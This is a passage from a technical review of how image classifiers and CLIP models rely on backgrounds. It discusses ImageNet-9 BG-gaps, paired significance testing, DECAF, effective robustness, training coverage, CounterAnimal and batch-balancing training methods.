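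All three gaps are well above the 6.0 points of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 from 2020, but this does not by itself show that newer encoders rely more on backgrounds. LeVLJEPA is more accurate than the ResNet-50 on both test sets, and its gap is larger because it leads by 8.7 points on Mixed-Same and by only 3.5 on Mixed-Rand.

The two classifiers were also trained differently, which probably affects the gap. The ResNet-50 never trained on the nine broad classes; Xiao and colleagues converted its 1,000 possible answers to those classes afterwards. The linear classifier trained on the nine classes directly, using pictures in which the background is a good clue to the class. If the encoder's 768 numbers represent the scene as well as the object, ordinary training will give some weight to the scene. Even among ResNet-50s trained on ordinary photographs, the gap ranged from 6.0 to 20.2 points,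 depending on the training set.

None of this proves that the linear classifier causes the larger gap, because the encoders also differ from the ResNet-50 in design and training data. The missing comparison would take little compute. Researchers could freeze all but the last layer of the ImageNet ResNet-50, replace that layer with a linear classifier trained on the same Original pictures, and check whether the gap stays near six points.

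### Whether one point is more than chance

The encoders differ from each other by a point or two, so a tester has to ask whether another 4,050 pictures of the same kind would put them in the same order. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ pictures, the standard error is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of LeVLJEPA's 79.75% on Mixed-Rand is 0.63 points, so the 95% margin is about 1.2 points either way. If LeVLJEPA and SigLIP had been tested on separate sets of pictures, the standard error of the difference between them would be 0.90 points and the margin 1.8, so their 1.4-point difference would be compatible with chance.

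But all the encoders saw the same pictures. A badly lit fish is hard for every classifier, and a difficulty that two classifiers share cannot explain a difference between them. A paired comparison uses only the pictures on which exactly one of the two is right. If $b$ is the number that only the first gets right and $c$ the number that only the second gets right, McNemar's test compares their difference with what fair coin tosses would produce:

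$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

A $z$ above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this test to two networks that classify gastrointestinal images. It also computes an interval for the difference in accuracy by repeatedly resampling the images, keeping both networks' answers with each image. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* calls an unpaired test in this situation "both invalid and less powerful".

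On Mixed-Rand, LeVLJEPA got 57 more pictures right than SigLIP. If exactly one of them was right on 10% of the pictures, or 405, then $z=57/\sqrt{405}=2.8$, which is clearly significant. At 5%, $z$ would be 4.0. The difference would lose significance only if exactly one was right on more than 846 pictures, or 21%. Encoders with the same design and training pictures probably disagree less than that, so the 1.4-point difference is probably not due to the choice of test pictures. The published accuracies do not include $b$ and $c$, which the exact calculation requires.

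Comparing two encoders' BG-gaps requires pairing their results by foreground, across both backgrounds and encoders. Each foreground adds 1 to a model's gap if the model is right only on Mixed-Same, −1 if it is right only on Mixed-Rand, and 0 otherwise. The gaps of SigLIP and LeVLJEPA differ by 0.20 points, or a net 8 foregrounds. That difference would be significant only if the two encoders' contributions differed on at most 16 of the 4,050 foregrounds, which is implausible, so it is not a basis for ranking them by BG-gap.

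That does not make their gaps equal. To support a claim of equality, a tester has to say in advance how large a difference would matter and then show that the data rule out anything larger. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* does this with a limit of three points, which suits a medical aid whose answers a doctor reviews. A limit of one point would demand much more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two models at the 5% level, a tester needs about

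$$n\approx 7.85\,\frac{\psi}{\delta^2}$$

pictures, where $\psi$ is the share on which exactly one model is right. For a one-point difference this comes to about 3,900 pictures if $\psi$ is 5% and 7,900 if it is 10%. ImageNet-9 has 4,050, so it is just large enough in the first case and too small in the second. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against getting this number by adapting a calculator made for separate samples. When two models are close, that shortcut gives only about half the number needed.

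All these calculations treat the pictures as a sample but the encoders as fixed, so they can show only that one particular encoder is better than another. *LeVLJEPA* makes a claim about a training method, and a second encoder trained by the same method from a different random start would have somewhat different scores. The paper doesn't report how much ImageNet-9 scores vary between such encoders. For its tests with language models it reports standard deviations over three runs, but those runs retrained only the small network that connects the frozen encoder to the language model.

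Other work separates variation in the encoder from variation in the linear classifier. *LEF-JEPA* (2026) trains three encoders independently for each method and starts every linear classifier from the same point, so the reported spread comes from the encoders. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) trains five linear classifiers on each of four encoders and averages the five, which removes most of the chance variation in the classifier. Pretraining one LeVLJEPA encoder took about 256 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors, but training more linear classifiers on the finished encoders would take very little.

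### When a picture needs its background

Averages also don't show which pictures a model gets right because of the background. To find out, Xiao and colleagues sorted each test picture by whether a network correctly classified the original, the same object in Mixed-Rand, and the background alone in Only-BG-T. They used the Mixed-Rand result as a proxy for how the network classifies the object, and the Only-BG-T result as a proxy for how it classifies the background.

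| Category | Original picture | Object on a random background | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background required | right | wrong | right |
| Background and object required | right | wrong | wrong |
| Background fools | wrong | right | wrong |
| Background and object fool | wrong | right | right |
| Background irrelevant | same result as on the random background | same result as on the original | either |

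For a ResNet-50 trained on the smaller Original set, the first two categories together made up about 35% of the pictures. Xiao and colleagues conclude that standard models require the background for a large part of the test set. Only about 3% of the pictures were "background fools", where the network classified the object correctly on a random background but gave the original picture the same wrong label as the empty scene.

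The share of pictures that require their background depends heavily on the network. The 35% figure comes from a network trained on little data, so it isn't a general fact about image classifiers. A picture counts as requiring its background if the network is right on Original and wrong on Mixed-Rand. The share of such pictures is at least the difference between the two accuracies and at most the error rate on Mixed-Rand. The network behind the 35% figure scored 86.0% on Original and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, so its share had to be between 32% and 46%. The same design trained on IN-9L scored 96.3% and 75.6%, so its share must be between 21% and 24%. For LeVLJEPA, the range is 17% to 20%.

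Some of the drop in accuracy also comes from editing, because the comparison starts from untouched photographs. The network had already lost 12.2 points on Mixed-Same. If Xiao and colleagues had started from Mixed-Same, the accuracies would establish only that at least 20% of the pictures depended on the class of the background. Each object also appears on only one random background, so "required" means that the network failed with that background, though it might have succeeded with another.

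"Background irrelevant" is a misleading name for the largest category, because it includes every picture that the network got wrong both times, even if it gave two different wrong answers. Xiao and colleagues note that the category remains sizable for a network trained only on backgrounds. That network scored 49.1% on Original and 17.1% on Mixed-Rand, so it must have got at least about 34% of the pictures wrong both times, and all of these count as "background irrelevant".

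The category also includes pictures where only the network's confidence changed. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) therefore measures a clue's influence by how far the predicted class's score falls when the clue is removed, whether or not the answer changes. A tester can do the same with ImageNet-9 by recording the probability of the correct class on each background.

### What DECAF adds to the size of a response

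Two models' probabilities can change by the same amount for different reasons. *DECAF*, an August 2026 preprint by Lei You, sorts such changes by how they develop as a picture becomes clearer. It averages and blurs a Mixed-Same picture and its Mixed-Rand counterpart to get a common starting image, then moves from that image to each picture in nine stages. At each stage $t$, the response $r(t)$ is the probability of the correct class on the Mixed-Same side minus the probability on the Mixed-Rand side. The final response $d$ is this difference for the two finished pictures.

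If $d$ is at least 0.02 in size, responses with the same sign as $d$ count as evidence $E$ and those with the opposite sign as contradiction $C$. If $d$ is smaller than that, every response counts as fragility $F$. Averaged over the stages,

$$\text{average of }|r(t)|=E+C+F.$$

Three pairs can each have responses that average 0.10 in size but score differently. In the first, the matching background raises the probability of "dog" at every stage, so the whole 0.10 counts as evidence. In the second, the matching background lowers that probability while the pictures are blurred and raises it only at the end, so most of the 0.10 counts as contradiction. In the third, the backgrounds affect the probability in the blurred pictures but not in the finished ones, so all of the 0.10 counts as fragility.

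The audit on ImageNet-9 covered 72 models. Twenty-four were existing ImageNet classifiers. The other 48 came from six designs, each fine-tuned twice on four kinds of training picture (Original, Mixed-Rand, Mixed-Next and Only-FG) to produce different degrees of reliance on the background. Lei You then defined three behaviours from the models' answers, without using the stages in between:

- Evidence: the model is right on Mixed-Same, and the random background changes its answer or lowers the probability of the correct class by at least 0.20.
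- Contradiction: a Mixed-Next background makes the model switch from the object's class to the background's class.
- Fragility: $d$ is below 0.02, but blurring, noise or another disturbance changes the answer or shifts the probability of the correct class by at least 0.20.

The main result comes from 32 of the models and 768 foregrounds. Lei You matched cases that had different behaviours but total responses differing by at most 5%, which gave 8,289 comparisons. In 96.4% of cases, the largest of $E$, $C$ and $F$ corresponded to a behaviour that the model showed, compared with 35.0% for the total response.

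The contrast is less impressive than it looks. A single total cannot show which of three categories applies, so 35.0% is close to what guessing would give. Part of the agreement also results from using the same cut-off of 0.02 to decide both whether a response counts as fragility and whether a pair can show the fragile behaviour. When Lei You instead tested how well the scores rank cases of similar total size, the result improved from 0.517 to 0.677, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

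The simplest measure, the size of $d$, needs only the two finished pictures and was the best at ranking the cases for background reliance. It scored 0.960, compared with 0.930 for $E$ and 0.900 for the total response. The paper says this is expected because background reliance is defined by a change between the same two pictures. A tester who only wants to know whether a model relies on the background can therefore subtract one probability from the other and skip the stages.

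The stages may be more useful for finding models that ignore the background in finished pictures but become unstable when a picture is disturbed. *DECAF* reports a ranking score of 0.878 for $F$ on this task and 0.433 for the total response. But by its definitions, $F$ equals the total response for every pair with $d$ below 0.02, and the paper says the test used only those pairs. The two scores should then be identical, so the published comparison must include other pairs or calculate the total differently.

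Results also depend on how the pictures become clear. When Lei You revealed them patch by patch instead of all at once, the total response was about 1.8 times as large and fragility more than quadrupled, but evidence hardly changed. The two procedures gave almost unrelated rankings of the models by total response, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.26. The rankings by evidence were much more similar, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.77.

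The three categories in *DECAF* describe how a model's output responds to a chosen pair of pictures. Lei You writes that the method "does not infer the latent cause" of that response. High fragility, for example, could mean that half-blurred pictures are unlike anything the model trained on, or that the model gives two classes nearly equal scores.

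## Separating background reliance from general accuracy and training coverage

A model can do well on a background test even if it relies on backgrounds as much as other models do. It may be better at recognising things in general, which raises its scores on every test. Or its training pictures may already include the contexts that the tester considers unusual, such as hundreds of pictures of cows on beaches. The score is still valid in either case, but it isn't enough to show that the model relies less on backgrounds.

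### Accuracy on the line

Models that do better on ordinary test pictures usually do better under a distribution shift too. Miller and colleagues (2021) called this pattern "accuracy on the line". As Li summarises their finding, accuracy under the shift is close to a linear function of ordinary accuracy once both are on a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy, written $\Phi^{-1}$, is the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, and 84% has a probit of about 1. The relation is then

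$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy under the shift})\approx a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy}).$$

Suppose that $b$ is 1 and $a$ is −0.8, so the shift costs every model 0.8 on this scale.

| Ordinary accuracy | Probit | Probit under the shift | Accuracy under the shift | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.04 | 51.7% | 28.3 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.48 | 68.5% | 21.5 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 0.84 | 80.1% | 14.9 |
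| 99% | 2.33 | 1.53 | 93.7% | 5.3 |

The gap shrinks from 28 points to 5, although all four models follow the same rule. Someone who saw only the gaps might think the last model is especially resistant to the shift.

To correct for this, a tester can fit a line to many models and measure how far each one lies above or below it. This distance is called effective robustness. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) calculates it for 89 models, comparing pictures in which features that merely accompany the class are prominent with pictures in which they are not. It fits the line to plain accuracies instead of probits:

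$$\text{effective robustness}=\text{acc}_{\text{bottom}}-\beta(\text{acc}_{\text{top}}).$$

Here "top" means the pictures with the most prominent accompanying features, "bottom" means those with the least prominent, and $\beta$ is the fitted line. One result is relevant to the large BG-gaps of the LeVLJEPA encoders. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, became much less robust by this measure when the researchers froze its image encoder and trained a linear classifier on the encoder's outputs using ImageNet. A linear classifier can therefore add some reliance of its own, as the comparison with ResNet-50 already suggested.

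### The ImageNet-9 trend

Xiao and colleagues plotted the accuracy of ImageNet-trained networks on each version of ImageNet-9 against their accuracy on ImageNet itself. Networks that scored higher on ImageNet generally scored higher on every version, including the pictures with no object in them, and the gaps between the three Mixed versions tended to narrow. MobileNet-v3 scored 67.9% on ImageNet, and the best of the five networks in their main table scored 80.0%. The better network scored 21.5 points higher than MobileNet-v3 on Mixed-Rand, 15.7 higher on Mixed-Same and 4.9 higher on Only-BG-T.

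Better networks therefore extract more information from backgrounds but are misled by them less, because their recognition of objects improved faster than their use of backgrounds. In the cow and camel example, the background no longer determines the answer once the object clue is 95% reliable, however well the model recognizes the background.

The published accuracies allow a rough check of how much of the narrowing general accuracy does not explain. The last column here is the probit of Mixed-Same accuracy minus the probit of Mixed-Rand accuracy.

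| Network | Trained on | BG-gap in points | Difference in probits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | IN-9L | 22.0 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-50 | IN-9L | 14.3 | 0.58 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | IN-9L | 12.6 | 0.54 |
| MobileNet-v3 | ImageNet | 13.6 | 0.36 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 8.7 | 0.29 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 6.0 | 0.21 |

Among the networks trained on IN-9L, the BG-gap falls by 9.4 points from AlexNet to the wide ResNet-50, but the difference in probits hardly changes. If the wide ResNet-50 had kept AlexNet's difference of 0.61, its gap would still have fallen to 14.5 points. About four fifths of the apparent progress is what higher accuracy alone would produce. The contrast between the two training sets survives the correction. For both designs that appear twice, the difference in probits is much smaller after training on ImageNet. (The check assumes a slope of 1, and a handful of networks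 cannot confirm that.)

Higher accuracy also did not come with a smaller BG-gap in the two experiments that Xiao and colleagues ran to explain this contrast. Finer labels slightly narrowed the gap but lowered accuracy on the original photographs. Extra data raised accuracy without narrowing the gap. If the difference in probits had stayed constant, the gap would have narrowed as accuracy rose, so the networks trained on more data may have relied on backgrounds slightly more than their accuracy would predict.

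Training on Mixed-Rand pictures moves a network well off the trend. Compared with training on the original photographs, it raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand by 17.3 points but lowered accuracy on the originals, so a general improvement cannot explain the gain.

As usual, classifiers that were more accurate on ImageNet also tended to be more accurate on Li's composites, even when the backgrounds were deliberately hard. On the new photographs, the correlation between the two accuracies, after a probit transform, was 0.87 over all 64 combinations of object and background, and 0.93 on the hardest pairing. The classifiers that were weakest on ImageNet tended to lose the most accuracy. A small drop in accuracy on the hardest pairing therefore partly reflects general accuracy.

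### When the line is itself a warning

A tidy line can also mean that the test is flawed. According to Li, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the line appears when a benchmark keeps the association between spurious features and labels the same in training and test, and that reversing the association should break the line.

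The cows and camels show one way this can happen. Suppose a model follows the background in a randomly chosen share $w$ of the pictures and the animal in the rest. The animal clue is right 80% of the time, and the background is right 90% of the time in training and a share $q$ of the time in the test. Then

$$\text{training accuracy}=0.8+0.1\,w,$$

$$\text{test accuracy}=0.8+(q-0.8)\,w.$$

If $q$ is 85%, models that use the shortcut more do better on both sets, so their scores lie on a rising line. If $q$ is 50%, the same models' scores lie on a steeply falling line. A rising line may therefore mean that the shortcut still helps on the supposedly shifted test.

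If the models differ mainly in how well they recognise the animals, their accuracies on the original and shifted test sets will rise together even when the shifted backgrounds are random. Mixed-Rand uses random backgrounds, so a remaining correlation between background and class cannot explain the rising ImageNet-9 trend. That possibility matters more for splits of real photographs, where the tester has to check whether the new contexts still favour the right class.

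A model with higher average accuracy can also do worse on a particular group of pictures. Say that 100 of 1,000 test pictures have misleading backgrounds. Model A gets 80% of the other 900 right and 60% of these 100, for an average of 78%. Model B gets 90% and 20%, for an average of 83%. Model B has the higher average but fails on most of the pictures that the tester cared about. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents OODSelect, a method for finding subsets of pictures on which models' accuracies follow a different pattern from the average. According to Li, the relations found in these subsets also hold for models left out of the selection. That check is essential, because a search through enough subsets will find some where accuracy falls as average accuracy rises just by chance.

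### Cows on beaches in the training data

Effective robustness corrects for general accuracy but not for coverage, the extent to which the training pictures already include the test's combinations of objects and backgrounds. A model with better coverage will have higher effective robustness for that reason alone.

Li's results hint at an effect of this kind. On the new photographs, the fifteen evaluation classifiers documented as trained only on standard ImageNet lost 7.2 points on the hardest pairing, while the five with further training data lost 4.6. But Li does not adjust this comparison for accuracy. If the five are also better classifiers, we would expect them to lose less anyway.

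Training coverage is hardest to rule out for CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) and its relatives. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder are trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. To classify a picture without further training, a tester writes a sentence such as "A photo of a cow" for each class and picks the one whose numbers best match the picture's. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures that it has not released. Other groups have trained CLIP models on LAION, a family of open collections gathered from the web.

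NICO's photographs come from the same web as the collections of captioned images used in earlier stages of training. A picture that a search engine ranks high for "dog on beach" probably has those words in or near its caption, so it is the kind of picture those collections would contain. A tester can keep beaches out of the last stage of training, but the model has usually already seen them in the earlier stages.

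Even rare combinations appear repeatedly in a large enough set of pictures. If one picture in 10,000 shows a cow, and one cow in 500 stands on a beach, then 400 million pictures include 80 cows on beaches. That is about half the number of pictures NICO has of dogs on grass. A model doesn't need to know how cows and beaches are related to name such a cow correctly.

Seeing objects against varied backgrounds in training doesn't always stop a model from relying on the background, though. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. CLIP's 400 million training pictures presumably included many ducks on grass, but it still recognised only 70.1% of waterbirds on land, compared with 88.3% on water. For landbirds, it recognised 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water.

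Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the role of coverage in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) by training CLIP models without the pictures that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own pictures are. These models lost little accuracy and still did far better under distribution shift than ImageNet-trained models with equal accuracy on ordinary test pictures. High similarity to the test pictures therefore cannot fully explain CLIP's accuracy under shift.

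This result doesn't rule out training coverage as an explanation for performance on NICO. The test sets were shifted versions of ImageNet, and the pruning removed training pictures similar to particular test pictures. A large collection can lose every near copy of the test's cows on beaches and still contain many other pictures of cows on beaches. Ruling out coverage for NICO would require removing whole combinations from the training data, such as all pictures of dogs on snow.

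*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that training about 28 small CLIP models on subsets of a LAION collection took about 8,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, or nearly 300 hours per model. It also reports training ResNet-50s on about a million ImageNet pictures that a filter had classed as natural photographs, with no significant difference from training on equally large random samples of ImageNet. A similar experiment with a filter for contexts would separate training coverage from other explanations much better than any comparison of finished models.

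Another way to isolate the effect of the data is to hold the data fixed and change how the model learns. For *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built ColoredCOCO, which has nine classes of object on coloured backgrounds. In the training set, 80% of the pictures in each class have the same background colour, and the test set breaks this link. They fine-tuned CLIP models by matching pictures with captions, and compared the result with ordinary training on the same pictures. Matching captions brought no real gain in robustness, even when the captions named the background colour. This makes it more likely that CLIP's good results elsewhere come from its data rather than from learning with captions as such.

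### CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues suspected that CLIP looked robust because researchers had designed the usual tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. They therefore built CounterAnimal, a test designed around the weaknesses of CLIP. It contains unedited photographs of 45 kinds of animal, each in two kinds of surroundings.

For each animal class they chose from ImageNet, Wang and colleagues took the latest 300 to 800 photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife sightings. They removed pictures that had wrong labels or technical faults, showed more than one class, or showed the animal too small or unclearly. They labelled the background of each remaining picture as one of 14 types, such as snow, grass, water, sky, road or human, and dropped those that were hard to label.

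In the last step, Wang and colleagues ran one CLIP model, a small vision transformer trained on LAION-400M, on all the photographs, with the names of all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers. They kept the animals for which accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the "hard" group. The finished set has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard pictures. For polar bears, the easy background is snow, where the model scored 97.6%, and the hard one is grass, where it scored 70.9%.

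Wang and colleagues chose the two groups by accuracy, not by how common the backgrounds are, but later papers often describe them differently. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image models, calls them "common" and "uncommon" and says that the first shows animals in their typical habitat. Wang and colleagues checked frequency afterwards by counting backgrounds among the 100 pictures in LAION-5B that best matched each animal's name. Of the 44 animals in their table, 36 appear more often on the easy background and seven appear more often on the hard one, such as the arctic fox (23 pictures on snow, 26 on grass). The mink has one picture of each. Many of the counts are tiny, such as the flamingo's, with one picture on water and none against the sky.

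In Wang and colleagues' main results, every CLIP model and every ImageNet model did worse on the hard group. Accuracy fell most for the CLIP model used to choose the backgrounds, from 67.1% to 37.0%. Larger models generally had smaller drops. More data made little difference. When the training set for the medium-sized model ViT-B/16 grew from 400 million to 2 billion LAION pictures, the drop only shrank from 20.9 to 20.0 points. With 2 billion pictures from a more strictly filtered collection, the drop was 14.4 points.

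The comparison between the two families needs the correction for general accuracy. Here are models with nearly the same accuracy on the easy group.

| Model | Training pictures | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.37% | 56.12% | 17.25 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.08% | 56.56% | 16.52 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.11% | 52.17% | 20.94 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.44% | 66.07% | 15.37 |
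| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.90% | 63.31% | 17.59 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.97% | 74.98% | 9.99 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.38% | 70.28% | 15.10 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12% | 81.47% | 7.65 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 |

In most of these matches, the ImageNet model scores about two to five points higher on the hard group, though OpenAI's ViT-B/16 is level with VGG-11. Wang and colleagues also fitted lines to both families and found the ImageNet models more robust. Their advantage on these pictures is much smaller than the 30-point drop for the model used to select them suggests.

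### Whether the comparison is fair

A test built from one model family's errors tends to appear more difficult for that family. To measure how much this matters, Wang and colleagues repeated the selection with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, producing a second set called CounterAnimal-I. The averages below are calculated from their published accuracy drops and exclude the two models used to choose the backgrounds.

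| Average drop in points | Backgrounds chosen with CLIP | Backgrounds chosen with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 CLIP models | 16.6 | 15.6 |
| 14 ImageNet models | 13.9 | 21.5 |

The ImageNet models do far worse when the selection is made with an ImageNet model, and the order of the two families reverses. The families contain models of different sizes, so changes along a row are more reliable than differences between rows. CounterAnimal by itself therefore cannot show that ImageNet models rely less on backgrounds. The project's web page, which has the earlier title *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, says flatly that ImageNet models "are more robust than CLIPs". In the later paper, Wang and colleagues' main claim is that CLIP may not rely *less* on spurious features than ImageNet models, and the two tests together support this more modest claim.

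They attribute the reversal to different spurious correlations in different training sets. But the CLIP models lose almost as much accuracy on backgrounds chosen with ResNet-50 as on those chosen with CLIP, so they share many of the difficulties of ImageNet models. The fifteen ImageNet models also share a training set, whereas the CLIP models learned from several. That could explain why the ImageNet models' results depend so much more on which model chose the backgrounds.

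The selection also exaggerates the drop for the model used to make it, because Wang and colleagues measured the drop on the same photographs they had selected for showing it. When they replaced their single sentence with an average over 80 wordings, this model's drop fell from 30.2 to 23.5 points. For some animals, the order of easy and hard backgrounds does not hold for other models. Beavers on grass belong to the hard group, but the medium-sized LAION-400M model did nine points better on them than on beavers in water. A fairer design would use a mixed group of models to choose the backgrounds and then test other models, as Li did.

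*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) raises a different objection, that the drop may have little to do with backgrounds. Its method groups the patches of a picture into regions, blocks the model from using each region in turn, and measures how far the match with the predicted class falls. An error counts as driven by the background if the most important regions lie mainly outside the animal. A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the background drove only 6.23% and 7.26% of those errors, respectively. Such errors occurred on about 2.0% of all easy pictures and 3.4% of all hard ones, so they account for roughly a tenth of the difference in error rates. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. Poses also differ between the groups, for instance among flamingos.

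Agarwal and colleagues count only errors, so their figures do not rule out that the model relies on backgrounds. Suppose a model can barely tell a water ouzel from similar birds but gets it right when there is a stream in the background. Without the stream, it has to rely on the bird alone and picks the wrong species. The method attributes this error to the bird, although the loss of the stream caused it. Agarwal and colleagues show a water ouzel that CLIP recognises by the water. To measure this kind of reliance, they would need to report how many *correct* answers depend on the background in each group.

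Wang and colleagues' own results confirm that similar animals are a large part of the problem. When they accepted the right name among a model's top five answers, the drop for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 shrank from 15.1 points to 2.9. Part of this shrinkage is again an effect of high accuracy, since the model scored 96.1% on the easy group by this measure. On the probit scale, the drop shrinks to about half its original size, rather than a fifth.

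Removing the background would be a more direct test. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, cut each object out with a segmentation program, place it on grey and classify the result. They report higher accuracy on every data set they tried, including CounterAnimal, Waterbirds and Mixed-Rand. One of their methods for choosing the right cut-out uses the correct label, and they present that method as a diagnostic rather than a usable classifier. For CounterAnimal, the informative figure is the difference in accuracy between the easy and hard groups after masking, because any remaining difference must come from the animals' appearance, the quality of the photographs or the masks rather than the scenery.

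### Newer vision-language models

Programs that answer questions about pictures often contain a CLIP-style image encoder and can inherit its reliance on backgrounds. Wang and colleagues tested two such systems from 2023 with 20 possible answers per animal. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 39.7% and LLaVA-1.5's from 40.1% to 30.1%. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 fell further on the same task, by 14.3 points, but it started from 86.4%. As a share of starting accuracy, MiniGPT-4 and CLIP each lost 17% and LLaVA-1.5 lost 25%, so the two systems are less accurate than CLIP without being more robust.

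*From What to How* (2025) traces CLIP's answers to components inside the network and measures how well a model separates real members of a class from misleading pictures that show only something associated with it. CLIP did better than linear classifiers, and larger versions did better than smaller ones. However, the misleading pictures included 50 artefacts already known from a particular data set. If that data set was ImageNet, CLIP had the same kind of advantage here that ImageNet models have on CounterAnimal. CLIP did worse than the linear classifiers when the class name was ambiguous, as with "crane", or the picture contained text.

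Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR, a set of images in which an image-editing model puts objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 different scenes. The accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points lower on these images than on the original photographs. Some classes hardly changed, while others lost more than 50 points. The average drop includes any damage done by the editing, because the comparison has no equivalent of Mixed-Same. The differences between classes are more informative, because editing faults could produce them only by affecting some kinds of object far more than others.

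### What to report with a score

To account for general accuracy, a tester should publish ordinary and shifted accuracy for the model and for a comparison group with a similar range of ordinary accuracy, then report how far the model falls from the line fitted to the group. If a model is on the line, its high score reflects general accuracy, and any claim that it treats backgrounds differently needs other evidence. The tester should also state how well context alone predicts the class in the test, because the line is weak evidence about background reliance if that shortcut still works. The tester should report these figures for each class as well. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, different models often had large gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69, so a few classes may account for much of an average drop.

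To address coverage, the tester should report how many training pictures, including those from pretraining, show each class in each test context. If the training data are open, a search like the one Wang and colleagues used gives a rough count, though 100 pictures per animal are too few for rare combinations. If accuracy is high only where the count is high, coverage is the more likely explanation. When developers keep the training data secret, testing on photographs taken after the data were collected rules out exact copies, but the model may still have trained on similar pictures, such as other cows on beaches. Pasted combinations that are rare in photographs, such as a fish on a road, reduce this problem, provided the tester also reports the effect of the pasting. The strongest evidence comes from a second model trained without the combinations in question. If it does as well as the first,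 its score cannot come from training on them.

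## Judging training methods that are presented as causal

Many papers use NICO or ImageNet-9 to argue for a new training method. A typical paper draws a causal graph, derives a training rule from it, and shows that the rule raises accuracy in unusual contexts. A real gain may still have little to do with the graph, because the new method often also uses more data, a different network or more tuning. A tester can check whether the graph matters by removing the causal part of the method, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the results.

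### Random backgrounds as the baseline

A simple way to reduce a classifier's reliance on backgrounds is to randomize them in the training pictures. In the cow and camel example, the background outweighed the animal because it pointed to the right class 90% of the time. If cows and camels each stood on grass half the time, the odds for a camel-like animal on grass would be

$$\frac{P(\text{cow})}{P(\text{camel})}=\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}=\frac14.$$

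The best statistical rule would then follow the animal every time, and ordinary training could find it without any change to the training method.

Xiao and colleagues tried this by training a network on Mixed-Rand pictures. It scored 17.3 points higher on Mixed-Rand and 22.3 points higher on Mixed-Next than a network trained on Original pictures. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five test versions that show the object.

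Training on Mixed-Rand lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021) reports 73.3% on Original for a ResNet-50 trained on Mixed-Rand, about 13 points below the 86.0% that Xiao and colleagues found after training on Original. Most of this loss probably comes from something other than the missing link between background and class. On Mixed-Same, where the background suits the class, the same two networks scored 71.5% and 73.8%, a difference of only 2.3 points. The Mixed-Rand network's training set contained no unedited photographs, so adding some would probably recover part of the loss.

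Randomizing the backgrounds is an intervention, but the researchers supplied the causal knowledge behind it, as with the grey digits in Colored MNIST. The network learned by ordinary training on data in which the background didn't help predict the label. A method presented as causal should therefore do better than ordinary training on randomized backgrounds, or do as well where nobody can edit the backgrounds.

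### Batch balancing

He and colleagues proposed a method that weights photographs instead of editing them. They call it CNBB, for "ConvNet with Batch Balancing".

Suppose a training set has 45 cows on grass, 5 cows on sand, 5 camels on grass and 45 camels on sand. If each of the 10 unusual pictures counts nine times as much as each of the others, the four groups have equal weight, and the background no longer predicts the animal. The drawback is that those 10 pictures now have half the total weight. The 100 pictures carry about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights.

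CNBB looks for such weights without knowing which features are animals and which are backgrounds. It borrows the idea from observational medical studies, where researchers weight patients so that those who took a drug and those who did not are alike in age and health. CNBB treats each feature in turn as the drug. For feature $j$, it divides a batch of pictures into those where the feature is on and those where it is off, and compares the weighted averages of all the other features, written $\bar g_{-j}$, in the two groups. The weights $w$ minimize

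$$\sum_j\left\lVert \bar g_{-j}^{\,\text{on}}(w)-\bar g_{-j}^{\,\text{off}}(w)\right\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert_2^2.$$

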